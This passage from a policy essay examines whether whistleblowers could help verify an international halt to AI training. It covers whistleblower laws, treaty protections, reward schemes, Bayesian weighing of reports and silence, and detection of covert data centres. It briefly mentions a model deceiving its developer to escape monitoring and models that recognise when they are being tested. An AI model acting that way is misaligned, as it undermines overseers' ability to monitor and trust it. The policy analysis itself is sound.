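The special protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably leaves out an engineer who keeps a cluster running, although she may be the best witness to a secret training run. She would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. An earlier version of SB 53 also covered contractors, but amendments removed them and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

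SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the employees it covers. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Luskin (2025) was critical overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to post workplace notices of employees' rights.

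SB 53 might not protect an employee who discovered that her company was secretly training a model for the Pentagon. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, has no specific protections for whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill included them but legislators took them out. The law firm Davis Polk lists their absence among the main differences from California's law. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets any member of the public report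 a critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A well-controlled training run that broke a promise to stop would not be such an incident. New York's general whistleblower law still applies to employees in the state.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows California's definition of a covered employee almost word for word. Its AI-specific protections leave out California's rules on the burden of proof and temporary court orders. But LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the bill also amended Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. From 2028, large developers must hire independent auditors every year. The auditors might well notice a secret training run, but they would not be the developer's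 employees.

The state laws may also not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a light national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

European law protects a wider group of people. Scher and colleagues point out that Recital 172 of the EU AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Those protections come from a 2019 directive that covers employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders, suppliers' staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers may go to the authorities without telling their employer first, and may go public in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

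Even so, the AI Act may not help verify a halt to training. It largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and it does not apply to AI systems used only for military or national security purposes. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know that a general-purpose model will cross a computing threshold. An employee could report a failure to do so, but once a company had notified the Commission, it could keep training without breaking this rule, even if it had promised a rival that it would stop.

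### The missing federal law

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators introduced in May 2025, would create one. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had backed the bill and argued that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive secrecy agreements discouraged staff from contacting the government. In July 2026 supporters were still urging Congress to pass the bill.

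The U.S. Senate bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, who report a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. If a company stopped training because of such a danger and then secretly resumed, that might count as a failure to respond appropriately. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, she could usually go to federal court. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. Companies could not use a contract to make her give up these rights.

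Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. It doesn't cover breaches of state law, even though most American AI law comes from the states. It also doesn't clearly cover people who test a developer's models while working for another organisation. They think the bill's phrase about failing to respond appropriately would let a company defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial.

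They also make two points that matter especially to AI researchers. Many have been promised company shares that they will receive only if they stay for several years, and courts disagree about whether whistleblowers can recover the value of such shares. Some also depend on their employer for a visa, which the bill does not protect. A foreign engineer who reported a secret training run could therefore lose both her shares and her right to live in the country.

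Gitau and colleagues would also presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. They would fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $200 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 for a false statement about risk.

### Telling a rival government

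All of these laws rely on a whistleblower reporting to authorities in her own country. That can work if a company, without its government's knowledge, breaks a promise to stop training. An engineer tells a regulator, the regulator stops the training, and the government informs the other country. But if the government ordered the training, she would be reporting it to the people responsible. She could tell the foreign verifier instead, but that might be a crime.

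The state laws do little to get an insider's report to a foreign government. In California, the attorney general may pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and must publish anonymous summaries once a year. A foreign verifier that relied on these summaries could wait many months and would not learn which company was involved. New York's office may share incident reports with "other governmental entities". The law leaves open whether that could include a foreign government, but a state office would be unlikely to share reports with one without federal approval.

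Suppose an American engineer shows a Chinese inspector records of a secret training job. At least three American laws could apply:

- Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, someone who steals a trade secret intending to benefit a foreign government can face up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine.
- If the records relate to national defence, the penalties for passing them to a foreign government can include life imprisonment or death.
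- If she works under the inspector's direction, prosecutors could charge her with acting as an unregistered foreign agent, which carries up to ten years.

It is less clear whether the bare fact that a company is still training counts as a trade secret, but she would be taking a serious risk by disclosing it. A 2016 law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to report a suspected crime, but only when they disclose them to American officials or lawyers.

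The federal whistleblower bill would not protect an engineer who gave records to a Chinese inspector, because it covers only a "lawful act" of reporting to American authorities or the employer. It might protect a colleague who reported the leak, since staff may report weak security that could allow a foreign entity to acquire advanced AI.

A Chinese engineer who told an American inspector the same thing would probably be in greater danger. China's Criminal Law punishes people who illegally supply state secrets or intelligence to foreigners, normally with five to ten years in prison, but with up to life or death in especially serious cases. State secrets can include scientific and technological information. A revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, also covers other documents and data related to national security and interests, a phrase broad enough to include almost anything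 about an advanced AI project. Giving companies' trade secrets to foreigners is a separate offence. China also pays citizens for tips about threats to national security, with 100,000 yuan or more for the most valuable, so a colleague could earn money by reporting her.

Governments could remove much of this danger by authorising narrow disclosures in advance. A law could let insiders disclose the few facts that a narrow interview would cover, such as where and when a job ran, and still prohibit the rest. An engineer who disclosed only these facts would be acting legally and would not have to rely on a prosecutor's leniency.

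### What the draft agreement would change

Scher and colleagues try to close this gap in Article X of their draft agreement. It protects anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation to the coalition's central office or to any member state. The violation could be a hidden data centre, a forbidden training run or a false declaration. Planned violations also count, so an employee who heard her managers planning to restart training could report the plan, which would give the verifier a much better chance of acting in time.

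The draft covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials. It also covers family members and close associates who help or are in danger, because a state that can't reach a whistleblower abroad may punish the people she left behind. Member states would have to do the following:

- prevent retaliation, including dismissal, threats, criminal charges, visa cancellation and travel bans
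- treat any secrecy contract as void where it would stop someone from reporting a violation
- protect the whistleblower's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary
- offer asylum or similar protection to whistleblowers and their families, with travel documents and a safe route out

These duties go well beyond existing arms control. Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA's inspection rules protects informants from government retaliation.

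Offering asylum has more precedent. In 1949 the United States began allowing up to 100 defectors a year to settle there permanently with their immediate families, if this served national security or intelligence work. A 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Scher and colleagues think that countries may need to amend or supplement it to make clear that AI whistleblowers qualify.

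Beri and Baker suggest that the United States could also give foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which it normally reserves for people who help with criminal or terrorism cases. Informants can receive at most 250 of these visas a year. A witness to secret training might not qualify unless breaking the agreement was itself a crime.

### Would a state keep these promises?

A government that has secretly broken its promise to stop training has shown that it will break the agreement when the stakes are high enough, and it would have an even stronger reason to silence a witness. It could charge her with tax fraud or some other unrelated offence and deny any link to her report.

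The draft treats mistreatment of a whistleblower as a violation in its own right. The agreement's Executive Council could respond by requiring extra monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, so either one, if accused, would help judge its own case. It could also block an inspection of the site the whistleblower named, because a challenge inspection would need the council's consensus.

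Article X protects whistleblowers' identities, but it also requires the central office to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese training run to that office, her report might go straight to Beijing. Even without her name, details that only a few people knew could identify her. The article does not specify which duty comes first. It would be safer to exempt whistleblowers' identities, and any details that could reveal them, from the sharing rule. Until that changes, a Chinese engineer might be wiser to tell American inspectors directly, since Article X also protects reports to a member state.

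Safe transit would probably be the hardest promise to enforce. An engineer whose employer holds her passport can't leave unless the state lets her, and asking for travel documents would reveal that she had talked. It might be better to routinely let staff and their families travel freely. If a state then stopped some of them from leaving, the verifier would have a reason to ask why. The state could claim to be protecting trade secrets, so the ban would not prove a violation.

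Even an honest state would have some reason to dislike these clauses. An engineer who wanted to move abroad could invent a secret training run, obtain asylum and take her employer's real secrets with her. The requirements of good faith and credible information are meant to prevent this, but the receiving country might have to decide whether to protect her before anyone could check her story. It could grant temporary protection and make it permanent later. An honest mistake should not count against an insider, because few people would come forward if one wrong detail could send them home to prison.

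The clauses would probably work best against a company that cheats without its government's approval, or a government that cheats in one secret programme but still values the agreement. Such a government might hesitate to arrest a well-known engineer if the arrest itself could lead to sanctions. The treaty could adapt the 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues proposed for employers, so that the state would have to justify any arrest made soon after a report. The rule would not help a whistleblower whose name the verifier was keeping secret, unless she had agreed that the verifier could name her if she disappeared.

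Each country would also need to write the protections into its own law, so that an engineer on trial could cite a domestic statute as well as the treaty. Otherwise, its courts might rule that the treaty binds only the state, as German courts did with the Treaty of Versailles.

If a company or state stops training voluntarily, without an agreement, Article X protects nobody. The verifier can offer asylum, but it cannot oblige the rival to allow disclosures or let anyone leave.

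### How reward schemes work

The SEC, which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known American scheme. Someone who voluntarily gives it original information can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects if the case leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Scher considers the scheme a direct model for AI and reports that it has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. People can remain anonymous, and the SEC also pays foreigners. In 2014 it awarded more than $30 million to someone living abroad.

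The scheme might already apply to a few broken promises about AI. If a publicly traded company told investors it had stopped training but then continued, it might have committed securities fraud. The SEC would have to show that the lie mattered to investors. The scheme would be much harder to apply to a privately owned company or a state laboratory.

Few tips earn an award. In 2024 the SEC received about 530 tips for every person it paid, or about 230 if we exclude two people who together sent more than 14,000. These ratios are only a rough guide to the odds, because an award usually comes years after the tip that earned it. An engineer with records of a secret training run would have much better odds than the average tipster, but she couldn't count on being paid.

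The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would create a similar scheme for illegal exports of AI chips. Beri and Baker think such a scheme could help the Commerce Department find smugglers. It could also help a verifier learn that a rival has more chips than it declared, though not whether the rival is using them for training.

### What would make the risk worthwhile?

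Suppose an AI engineer earns $1 million a year. She thinks that if she reports her company, there is a 50 percent chance that nobody in the industry will hire her for five years. Her expected loss is $2.5 million. She also thinks that she has a 20 percent chance of receiving a reward. If money were all that mattered to her, the reward would have to exceed:

$2.5 million ÷ 0.2 = $12.5 million

California's largest fine for a single violation is $1 million. The state pays no rewards, but if it adopted the SEC's upper limit of 30 percent, the insider would receive at most $300,000. With a 20 percent chance of getting it, the reward would be worth $60,000 to her, less than 3 percent of her expected loss. The SEC pays rewards only when the penalty is more than $1 million, so under its rule she would get nothing. Even the $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois would bring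 her at most $900,000.

The regulator would have to collect about $42 million to pay her $12.5 million from a 30 percent share of the fine. That is realistic only if fines grow with a company's size. A fine of 1 percent of revenue on a company that takes in $20 billion could fund a $60 million reward. The EU can already fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue for breaking the AI Act, but it does not have to share any of the money with whistleblowers.

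Protection and rewards can partly replace each other. If better laws cut the engineer's expected loss from $2.5 million to $500,000, the reward she needs would fall from $12.5 million to $2.5 million. With no change in the law, raising her chance of payment from 20 to 50 percent would reduce the reward she needs to $5 million. A government could raise that chance by promising a fixed payment for an accurate report, whether or not it collects a fine.

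A fixed payment would also encourage faster reporting than a percentage reward, which may tempt an insider to wait while the violation, and the eventual fine, grows larger. For a halt to training, the verifier could pay the full amount if an insider reports within two days of discovering the violation, and less after that. It could also pay only the first person to report, so that 300 employees who knew the same secret would each worry that somebody else would claim the money. But people in a hurry will check less before they report.

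### False tips and moral motives

Higher rewards also attract liars. Beri and Baker cite work by Yehonatan Givati, a legal economist who has studied the best size for a whistleblower reward. His theory weighs the personal cost of speaking up against the risk that someone will make a false report. A simplified version of this trade-off uses five quantities:

- L is an honest insider's expected loss from reporting.
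- M is the value, in money, that she places on doing the right thing.
- q is her chance of being paid.
- C is what a liar expects to lose by inventing a report, including any punishment.
- f is the chance that the verifier believes the liar and pays.

An honest insider gains by reporting if the reward exceeds (L − M) ÷ q, and a liar gains if it exceeds C ÷ f. A good reward is therefore above the first amount and below the second.

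The engineer in the example needed $12.5 million when M was zero. Suppose a liar has a 1 percent chance of fooling the verifier and expects to lose $50,000. Any reward above $5 million would then attract liars, so no single amount would bring in the engineer and keep liars out. The verifier could fix this by checking reports more carefully, since cutting the liar's chance of success to 0.2 percent would mean that lying did not pay until the reward reached $25 million. Harsher punishment for deliberate lies would also help, but it might scare off honest people who feared that nobody would believe them.

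The available evidence suggests that rewards bring in useful reports as well as bad ones. A 2021 study by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos looked at lawsuits in which American whistleblowers can claim a share of money recovered for the government. Where court rulings made these rewards more attractive, people filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated cases for longer, and a larger share ended in a settlement, which suggests that most of the extra lawsuits weren't worthless. But these whistleblowers usually need a lawyer and must prepare a legal case. An anonymous web form, which requires neither, would probably attract far more worthless reports.

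Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found signs in their study of corporate fraud that money encourages employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where lawsuits that reward whistleblowers are common, but only 14 percent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. If rewards tripled the chance that an AI employee would speak out, from 0.1 to 0.3 percent a year, the chance of hearing from at least one of 300 people within a year would rise from 26 to 59 percent. Over the 4.5 days that a large cluster might need for a training run, it would rise only from about 0.4 to 1.1 percent.

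Rewards may also weaken people's moral motives for coming forward. Someone willing to expose a dangerous secret on principle might feel insulted by a payment, or fear that colleagues would see her as greedy. In experiments, the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that rewards could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already felt strongly that the conduct was wrong. Small rewards are especially risky because they can make a moral act look like a transaction without making up for what the insider loses by reporting.

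In the study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers mentioned earlier, moral motives came first even though the law offered 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. The money may still have mattered, since the study left out people who stayed silent. Beri and Baker cite work by Heyes and Kapur showing that the best policy depends on why people report. For AI researchers who fear a catastrophe, it might make sense to present the money as compensation for a lost career and let them give it away. A supplier's accountant with no strong views about AI might respond better to a plain cash offer.

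### Who pays when the violator is a state?

The SEC can give whistleblowers a share of the fines it collects from companies, but a foreign government that secretly resumes training is unlikely to pay a fine. If the reward depends on a fine, a person who reports this most dangerous kind of violation may get nothing.

The verifier's government could pay whistleblowers from its own budget. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme, for example, offers millions of dollars for information about terrorists and some foreign cyber attacks. A reward of $12.5 million would be small compared with the cost of a leading AI data centre. But a payment from a rival government makes a whistleblower look like a spy, and it would give prosecutors in the whistleblower's own country an easy argument. Scher and colleagues leave rewards out of the main text of their draft, noting that people might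 see them as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

A shared fund would make this accusation less convincing. Each state could deposit money when it joined the agreement, and an independent panel could pay anyone whose report proved correct, whichever country had cheated. If two states each deposited $250 million, the fund could pay 40 rewards of $12.5 million. The fund would be more dependable than Szilard's plan to make the accused government pay, because a cheating state could not withhold money it had already handed over. The panel would need the power to pay without the accused state's consent.

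An engineer still living under the government she exposed could hardly spend $12.5 million without someone noticing. The fund could hold the money until she left, or pay it to relatives abroad. If she expected a long prison sentence or feared for her parents, she might refuse any sum. A safe way out for the whole family would then matter more to her than a larger reward.

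## How much should a report, or silence, change one's mind?

Better laws and larger rewards might persuade an engineer to tell a verifier that her company has secretly resumed training. The verifier would have to decide how much to believe her. If months passed and nobody came forward, it would have to judge how strongly the silence suggested that training was still halted.

Probability theory offers one rule for both cases. Evidence should change the verifier's opinion according to how much more probable that evidence is if the rival is cheating than if it is complying. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, then says:

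odds of cheating afterwards = odds of cheating beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds of cheating are the chance that the rival is cheating divided by the chance that it is complying. Evidence that is equally likely in either case should not change those odds. Cooling noise from a data centre that still serves customers comes close to this, because the servers need cooling either way.

### A worked example

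Suppose a verifier starts out 70 percent sure that a halt to training is real. The odds of cheating are then 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Over three months of watching, the verifier has a 5 percent chance of receiving a false report, whether or not the rival is cheating. If the rival is cheating, there is also a 53 percent chance of a true report. That figure is the leak model's result for 300 people who each have a 1 percent yearly chance of speaking.

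If the rival is cheating, the chance that neither a true nor a false report arrives is 0.47 × 0.95, or about 45 percent, so the chance of at least one report is about 55 percent. If the rival is honest, the chance is 5 percent. A report is therefore about 11 times as likely if the rival is cheating. It raises the odds of cheating from 0.43 to about 4.7, which lowers the verifier's belief in the halt from 70 to 17 percent. Silence is about twice as likely if the rival is honest, so it raises that belief from 70 to 83 percent.

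| Chance that a true report would surface in three months | Belief in the halt after silence | Belief in the halt after a report |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 83% | 17% |
| 7% | 72% | 50% |

In the second row, each person is only a tenth as likely to speak. The verifier learns almost nothing from silence, because it would expect silence whether or not the rival was cheating. A report is also weaker evidence than before, because true reports are so rare that a report would be about as likely if the rival were honest as if it were cheating.

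How much a report should change one's mind depends heavily on the risk of false reports. If that risk were 1 percent instead of 5, a report in the first row would cut belief in the halt to 4 percent. If it were 20 percent, belief would fall only to 43 percent. Neither change would affect the value of silence as evidence, because a false report is equally likely to be absent whether or not the rival has halted.

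The example allows only two possibilities, a complete halt or a violation that lasts all three months, but a company might stop most of its training and quietly continue the rest. It also treats all reports alike, though a dated job record deserves more weight than an anonymous email. It assumes that false reports are equally common everywhere, but a frightened workforce may send few reports, true or false. Nobody has measured the 70 percent, the 5 percent or the leak rates, so a verifier should use the calculation to see which assumptions matter and shouldn't treat 83 percent as a measurement.

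### How reassuring can silence get?

If the 300 employees speak at the higher rate, a year of silence would raise belief in the halt to about 98 percent. If there is an even chance that nobody at the company would ever talk, a year of silence would raise it to only 82 percent, and ten more years would hardly raise it further.

The rival may also be suppressing reports. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that a determined adversary might physically or digitally block employees from contacting a verifier. To learn more from silence, the verifier has to show that staff could have spoken, for instance by meeting them regularly in a building the rival doesn't control.

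### When two reports are really one

If a second report of secret training comes through an unconnected channel and is as reliable as the first, the verifier should multiply the odds of secret training by 11 again, which lowers its belief in the halt to about 2 percent. If the second informant is only repeating the first, that belief should stay at 17 percent.

The verifier often won't know whether a second report is independent or repeats the first. If there is an even chance that it is a repeat, the second report multiplies the odds against a halt by about 1.5 instead of 11, and belief in the halt falls only to 12 percent. Even a moderate risk of repetition therefore removes most of the value of a second report.

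It can be hard to tell when several reports repeat the same source. Two friendly governments may each pass on a warning from the same agent without naming him. A journalist may quote an official who was relying on that warning, and an intercepted phone call may show a manager discussing the journalist's article. The verifier would then have four reports that all depend on one witness. For each report, it should ask who first saw the training run and how the news travelled from that person. American agencies made a serious mistake of this general kind over Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories, when they treated weak sources as support for a fabricator's account.

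### Planted reports

A false accusation could benefit a third country that wants the halt to collapse or a competitor that wants the rival punished. The rival itself might send false reports to discredit real ones, as Rotblat feared. If such schemes raised the chance of a false report from 5 to 30 percent, a report would reduce belief in the halt only from 70 to 51 percent. Mulligan expects AI to make disinformation much more common, which would make false reports more likely.

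A rival can plant good news more easily. Suppose an honest rival has a 60 percent chance of producing an insider who says that the machines are idle, and a cheating one has a 50 percent chance of arranging the same statement. Hearing it should raise the verifier's confidence that the rival is honest only from 70 to 74 percent. Detail, consistency and sincerity strengthen the account as evidence only if a cheating rival would have trouble imitating them.

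### Analysts who expect cheating

A suspicious analyst may reasonably start out thinking there is only a 5 percent chance that the halt is real. Three months of silence should raise her estimate to about 10 percent, which still leaves her very doubtful.

She would be wrong to treat the silence as a sign of good concealment and become more suspicious. In the first row of the table, the chance of a report is about 20 percent and the chance of silence about 80 percent. Her belief in the halt would be 17 percent after a report and 83 percent after silence, and the average of these, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the original 70 percent. Bayes' rule always gives this result, so if a report would lower belief in the halt, silence must raise it at least a little. An analyst who becomes more suspicious in both cases has stopped using the evidence, as American analysts largely did with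 Iraq.

Counting the same suspicion twice is harder to notice. An analyst who distrusts the rival may decide that accusations against it are rarely false, and lower her estimate of the risk of a false report from 5 to 1 percent. The report then cuts her belief in the halt to 4 percent instead of 17. But she had already taken her distrust into account when she set her starting belief at 70 percent. She could avoid this by asking someone who doesn't know which country is involved to estimate the risk from the track records of similar sources.

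### When the news comes too late

A cluster of 100,000 chips might need 4.5 days for a training run. Even at the higher leak rate, the chance of a true report in that time is only 3.6 percent. If the verifier hears nothing during those days, its confidence that the rival has halted should rise from 70 to 71 percent.

Daley (2026) says in *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, that detecting a training run after the rival has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He proposes that chips produce evidence of their use during training, and that the verifier be able to challenge suspicious activity quickly.

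Even if a late report shows beyond doubt that the rival trained a model in March, a verifier reading it in June also wants to know whether the rival is training one now. A past violation makes a current one more likely, though the rival may have stopped once it had what it wanted.

### Would anyone notice a secret AI project?

All these calculations depend on the chance that a true report would surface. People who have studied the problem disagree about how easily a covert project would be discovered, and much of the disagreement is about the project's size.

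Scher and colleagues are fairly optimistic about catching large projects. Their draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues think states could locate existing chips by combining supply records, power monitoring, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers, because leading AI work needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They are less sure that these methods would catch small efforts.

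*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding data centres becomes intractable as they get smaller. Satellites can reliably find those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. That threshold is more than 600 times the limit in the draft agreement. Smaller sites also employ fewer people, so the sites satellites may miss have fewer potential whistleblowers.

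A rough estimate shows how much this gap matters. If each H100 does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about three days, while a site with 16 would need about five years.

Koopmanschap and Barten also describe how the research organisation Epoch AI tried to catalogue leading data centres from public sources. Epoch AI located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Governments could probably do much better, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no spies. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten think is possible, they would need to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

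Chip smuggling offers some evidence of how much investigators miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) drew on indictments and investigative reporting to count almost 300,000 H100 equivalents in documented cases of chips sent to China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. It estimated the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. Investigators had therefore found between a fifth of the smuggled computing power and nearly all of it, and probably a bit less than half. A state hiding chips it already legally owned would need no smugglers or crooked dealers, so it might leave fewer traces.

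Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence unclear, while Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence as probably the best ways to find covert projects. The two views are compatible, but neither gives a verifier a number. A verifier who took "unclear" to mean that 53 and 7 percent were equally likely would be 77 percent sure of the halt after silence and 26 percent sure after a report.

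Scher also gives a reason to start out more confident that a rival is complying. If an agreement made advanced AI research a crime, most people and investors would leave the field, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. This figure is speculative, and it is weak evidence about a government that runs a secret project itself, because that government can promise its staff that nobody will prosecute them.

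### The numbers in *Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. A supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

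In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. In *Introducing Plan A*, a summary of the scenario, Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, writes that the two countries find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that the cheater would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 percent.

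A quarter of one percent is still 500,000 chips, which could finish the 4.5-day training job in less than a day. *Plan A* can tolerate such a project because everyone else continues to develop AI in the open with far more chips. In a halt, nobody else would be moving ahead. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this difference when readers asked about a stricter plan, in which governments would destroy the factories that make AI chips. It said a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under *Plan A* but might gain a great deal if the rest of the world had stopped.

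The reader who had suggested destroying the factories was less worried, putting the chance that spies would discover a covert project above 70 percent. This reader also expected that both governments would be too afraid of AI to try one, and that most of the hidden chips would break within about five years. Another participant answered that even a frightened government could gain an advantage by secretly building a somewhat stronger AI than its rival's. If spies do have a 70 percent chance of discovering a secret project, a verifier who starts out 70 percent sure of the halt and never hears of such a project should end up about 89 percent sure.

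Better algorithms could make all these estimates too optimistic. Alexander warns that such agreements would become impossible once a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous AI, since anyone could hide that many computers. Other critics doubt that governments would agree on what they had found. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, whereas signs of dangerous AI progress would go to a panel of experts known for disagreeing with one another.

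A verifier would also have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could live with, and neither came from a technical expert. The two countries failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

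Politicians may also use technical doubts to get the outcome they want. During the test-ban debate, one doubt was whether a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley says this was a real possibility, but opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions that made it look easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Opponents of an AI halt could similarly treat every imaginable hidden data centre as proof that no agreement can work.

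### Checking a person's report against other evidence

Suppose an engineer reports that a particular data centre restarted training at two o'clock on Tuesday morning, and the verifier's belief in the halt drops to 17 percent. The verifier can look for a jump in the site's power use at that time. If such a jump has an 80 percent chance of appearing when the rival is cheating and a 10 percent chance when it is not, finding one would reduce belief in the halt to about 3 percent. Finding none would raise it to 49 percent. A jump would be much weaker evidence if the site also served customers. If ordinary business gave a 60 percent chance of a jump even without cheating, finding one would reduce belief only from 17 to 14 percent.

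Two pieces of evidence are independent if whatever might make one wrong would not also make the other wrong. The engineer may be lying, mistaken or repeating gossip, and none of these would change the reading on an electricity company's meter. But the reading is much less independent if the rival supplies it, because a rival that can send a false informant can also send a false power record. A satellite picture taken by the verifier is better, but it shouldn't count as a separate confirmation if the analyst saw nothing unusual in it until she read the engineer's report.

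*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests several kinds of evidence that don't depend on a witness. Infrared images can show heat from a concealed data centre, electricity records can show that a site uses more power than its declared work requires, and customs records can trace the parts needed to build one. Customs records would be useful for checking an accountant's claim that her company secretly bought 20,000 chips last year, but not for checking whether a data centre restarted on Tuesday.

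None of these methods identifies the model that the rival is training. A spy might report that a secret model can now do a certain kind of work, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that hacking could also reveal how capable a secret project's AI has become, though it estimates that making this feasible would take one to three years. If the hackers found the model only because the spy told them which computer to enter, their discovery would still confirm the spy's report, provided the spy could not have put the model there.

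Scher describes how inspections of declared computers could help expose a secret project. A project with only a few chips might develop a new training method and then want to use it on a large, monitored cluster. Inspectors reviewing the code there might notice the unpublished method, which would support an insider's claim that the company had a hidden research team. They could also test the company's models for unexplained improvements. Scher cautions that such test results could justify an investigation but not prove a violation, partly because some models now recognise when they are being tested.

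The verifier should decide what to look for before it looks. If it searches ten unrelated records for anything odd on Tuesday night, and each has a 10 percent chance of showing something odd on any night, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will seem to confirm the report. It could also ask the engineer for a detail that only an insider could know and nobody can check yet, such as what time on Friday her team plans to stop the job for repairs. Someone making up a report can look up last week's power cut, but would have trouble guessing when the site's power use will next fall.

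## How can secret evidence be used?

A verifier may be almost certain that a rival has secretly restarted training but unable to prove it to anyone else. Publishing the details of an engineer's report could send her to prison, and if the verifier published an intercepted phone call, the rival would stop using that line. But if the verifier keeps the evidence to itself, other governments may refuse to act on its word alone, especially those that remember Curveball, the Iraqi informant whose false claims about biological weapons were used to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

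### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations but hold back for fear of exposing how they got it. An international body that can keep secrets could ease this problem by receiving a state's evidence in confidence, then analysing it and acting on it without publishing it.

Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The fall is harder to interpret than the increase in sharing, because nobody can count facilities that are still secret. The IAEA also gained stronger inspection rights from 1997, which may explain some of the change. One drawback of the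 arrangement is that states that supply intelligence gain some influence over a body that is supposed to be neutral and open.

Inspectors and spies also need each other for practical reasons. Acton (2014) points out in *International Verification and Intelligence* that national intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret cheating, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a site and determine whether cheating occurred.

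Besides protecting sources, a government may keep quiet to avoid weakening the rules. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can do this, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. If a government announced that one company had broken a training halt, other companies might restart training before anyone had checked the claim.

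### Three years of watching Fordow

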